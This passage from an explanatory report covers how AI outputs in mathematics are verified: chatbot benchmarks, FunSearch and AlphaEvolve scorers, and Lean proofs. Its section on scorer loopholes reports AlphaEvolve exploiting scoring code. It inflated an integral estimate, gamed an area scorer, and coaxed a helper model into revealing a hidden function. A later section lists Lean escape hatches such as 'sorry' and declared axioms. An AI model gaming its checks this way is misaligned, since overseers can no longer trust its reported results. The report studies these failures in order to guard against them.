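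Full Fact's daily record could provide better evidence. If a chatbot's answers improved suddenly, the record would show when, and whether the change followed the first report. But Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers with that report, so a chatbot with web search could now find the right answers on Full Fact's website, though it might still answer wrongly. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after publishing articles that corrected them. Full Fact could test whether the published answers explain an improvement by keeping some questions private, as Artificial Analysis does.

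## Proof checkers and scoring programs

Testing a chatbot's answers about the news takes journalists or fact-checkers, who can grade only a small share of them. In parts of mathematics and computing, a program can check answers quickly enough to grade every one a model produces. The model may still produce thousands of false answers, but the program discards them before a user sees any. However, somebody has to write that program, and models' wrong answers have often passed because of gaps in it.

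### Propose, score, discard

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. A person gives it a simple starting program and a scorer, a second program that runs the first and rates its output. A language model writes variations on the starting program, and the scorer rates each one. FunSearch drops those that fail or score badly and gives the best back to the model to vary again. It found larger cap sets (patterns of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first results on open problems to come from language models.

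AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs the same loop on longer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool. The most detailed account of its use in mathematics comes from Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, reproduces a comparison of the two systems:

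| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time allowed to score a candidate | 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |

The mathematicians mostly had AlphaEvolve write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of objects.

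One of their problems was the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is 6. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

For this problem, AlphaEvolve proposes 593 directions, and a simple scorer places a sphere of radius 1 in each direction so that it touches the central one. If the centres of two spheres are less than 2 apart, the spheres overlap, and the scorer adds the shortfall to a penalty. A correct arrangement has a penalty of zero across all 175,528 pairs. Because computers round numbers, the team accepted a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that an exact arrangement exists close by. None of these checks requires trusting the model. However, the scorer doesn't show that 593 is the maximum, and mathematicians have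 ruled out only numbers above 868.

The team tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

A valid answer can still be a poor one. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stayed between −2 and 2, whether one added every term, every second term, every third term and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The scorer rejected invalid sequences, but AlphaEvolve reached only 200 terms without advice and 380 after the mathematicians suggested a pattern to try.

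Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours on average to set up a problem, but other users may need longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. These experts learned some of what they wanted only by seeing results, as did the practitioners who changed their criteria while grading tweets.

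### Loopholes in the scorer

Tao wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in the team's scoring code, in a blog post preserved as neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. Models trained on factuality scores also learned to exploit them. AlphaEvolve's scorers used exact arithmetic rules instead of a language model's judgement, but most still needed care.

The team's first problem was to find a function that made a certain integral as large as possible. A computer estimates an integral by sampling the function at many points, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the function jumps wildly between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing such functions and got impossibly high scores. The team now recommends allowing only step functions, which prevent this error because they stay flat over intervals of fixed width. This restriction worked on several related problems.

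A second loophole came from a mathematical mistake in the scorer. The problem was to find the smallest share of possible triangles that a large network can contain, given its share of possible links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The scorer plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving a better score for a smaller area. But the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line can pass beneath it.

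In the known solution, a network with half of all possible links need not contain any triangles, while one with two thirds of the links must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. A straight line between those two points gives 13.3% at a link share of 60%, but the true minimum there is 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the area under the true curve as it could, and its total area came out smaller than the true minimum.

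The team rewrote the scorer to give credit only for what can be proved from each network. Removing links can't add triangles, so a network's triangle share is also achievable at any lower link share. Adding links raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the link share. At 60%, the two networks above give upper limits of 22.2% and 30% on the minimum triangle share, and the scorer uses the lower one. That limit is valid, though higher than the true minimum, and AlphaEvolve can reduce it only by finding a better network. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

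In the third case, the test itself included a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that could identify hidden mathematical functions by questioning a cheap language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve's programs began to word their questions so that the model revealed the function anyway, for instance by starting a reply with "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The team then treated any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the function, but its answers were often wrong, and the finished program was less reliable than the team had hoped.

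Rounding errors can also let invalid solutions score well. For one family of problems, the team used a fast scorer with ordinary rounded numbers and a slower one that calculated with exact fractions. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team required the contacts to fall within a fixed box, because small numerical errors could otherwise let nearly parallel cylinders pass as touching.

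A scorer can also test less than the prompt specifies. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one empty cell in every row and column. The prompt called for a method that worked for every grid size, but the scorer tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square and gave inconsistent results for other sizes. The program met the narrower objective in the code without saying anything false or using a trick.

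An unexpected score can be correct. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of the answer that Georgiev and colleagues expected. They eventually realised that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, and that AlphaEvolve's answer fitted it. As a result, they proposed two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

A scorer can confirm that 593 particular spheres fit together, but confirming a claim about infinitely many cases requires a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

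To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one first defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k*. The theorem is that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. In the proof, *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, so *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), and *k* + *m* is the whole number that the definition requires. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked or from a few basic axioms. If a model wrote *a* + *b* = 2*km* instead, the kernel would reject the proof, even if the explanation around it were convincing.

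OpenAI used Lean for its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which it published on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how waves focus. A wave can focus extremely sharply, but only briefly, so the focusing is usually much milder than at its peak. According to Yang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and has published both.

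A year earlier, formalising a new proof was much harder. Georgiev and colleagues worked in finite number systems on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second Google system wrote a proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

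Only some of the results from a single model may have been formalized in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new papers by an internal model. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists 188 of them and marks the groups of papers that have a Lean version. He quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Readers need a specialist to check a paper without a Lean version. When OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

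Formal checking need not be expensive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) put the token cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model that found them then formalised each argument in Lean.

Lean also has loopholes, but they are few and easy to look for. The word "sorry" marks a gap that the writer intends to fill later. A writer can also declare new axioms, so a model could declare the conjecture itself an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The native_decide command relies on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of the August release by the company noze, reports that the ten main files contain none of these and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also included material for rechecking the proofs with a separate kernel.

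### True theorems that miss the point

The kernel checks the theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean. It can't check whether that theorem means the same as its English version.

The twin prime conjecture shows how easily the two can differ. In English, it is the claim that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. Here are a correct translation and an invented faulty one:

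- For every number *N*, there is a number *p* such that *p* is greater than *N*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.
- For every number *N*, there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

The faulty version is trivially true. Let *p* be zero. Zero is never greater than *N*, so the condition after "if" never applies and there is nothing left to prove. Lean would correctly accept this as a proof of the faulty version, but it does not prove the twin prime conjecture.

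Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. With natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because the type has no negative numbers. A formula can therefore mean something different in Lean than it does on paper. noze points out that a bad translation produces no error message and results in "a theorem that is true and off target".

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and that saving is a large part of Lean's value. But if a statement depended on 20 new definitions and each had an independent 1% chance of being subtly wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 18%. Definitions from Lean's shared library are safer, since many people have already used them.

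Researchers could measure how often translations go wrong by giving the formal statements to mathematicians who hadn't seen the papers, asking them to write each one in English, and comparing the results with the original claims. A test that only counted how many statements Lean accepted would miss these errors.

A correct formal theorem can also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, which the theorem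 Lean accepted doesn't establish.

### Novelty, credit and other claims in prose

Lean doesn't check a paper's statements about who proved what before, why a result matters or whether it is new. A model could write a correct proof and cite a nonexistent article when introducing it. In its October release, OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition in future papers. It has since described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

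An announcement can also claim more than the proof shows. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite at some points. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. But the proof OpenAI published supported a narrower claim than its announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

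There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work. OpenAI denied this and said it had begun on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. It said it had used about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. The Lean proof can't help settle the dispute, which is about what people knew and when.

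Even accurate scores can support a false conclusion. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve did slightly better than the known general limit with primes of around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the numbers being relatively small and would disappear as they grew. A claim of a better general limit would therefore have been false, even though the scorer had calculated every figure correctly.

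Checking a proof also does not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. OpenAI's model solved a problem in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. He calls the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque".

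### A cheap and complete test

Checking every candidate works this well only if the test takes little enough computation to run on all of them and is complete enough to reject nearly all the false ones. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* similarly requires that either a computer or an expert confirm that AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science are correct.

Completeness matters more than one might expect. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's candidates is correct and the test never rejects a correct one.

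| Share of wrong candidates that pass | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 3% |

The last row matches the shop's LLM judge, which missed 30% of hallucinations. Such a judge is useful when most replies are already correct, but it can't pick out a rare right answer from many wrong ones. The table also assumes that the wrong candidates don't change. A system that keeps the highest scorers and builds on them will produce more and more of whatever the test wrongly accepts, as AlphaEvolve did with its networks.

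People are too expensive to use for this job. At the Meta team's estimate of $4 per long answer, checking 1,000 candidate answers to a single question would cost $4,000.

Some everyday tasks have a complete test that is easy to run. For example, a program can check whether a staff rota leaves any shift uncovered or gives anyone two shifts at once. More often, the easy test covers only part of what matters. A program can look up whether a court case exists, but it can't reliably determine whether the case supports the lawyer's argument. It can find a quotation in an article, but it can't easily determine whether the quotation is misleading out of context. Software tests can show that a program works on the cases somebody thought to include, but it may still fail on others.

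Many questions people ask a chatbot have no such test. No program can determine whether a patient's chest pain can safely wait until morning, whether a meeting summary is fair to everyone who spoke, or why a shop's sales fell last month. If a client asks how a judge will rule next week, the ruling will fully test the answer, but too late to stop the client from acting on a wrong one.
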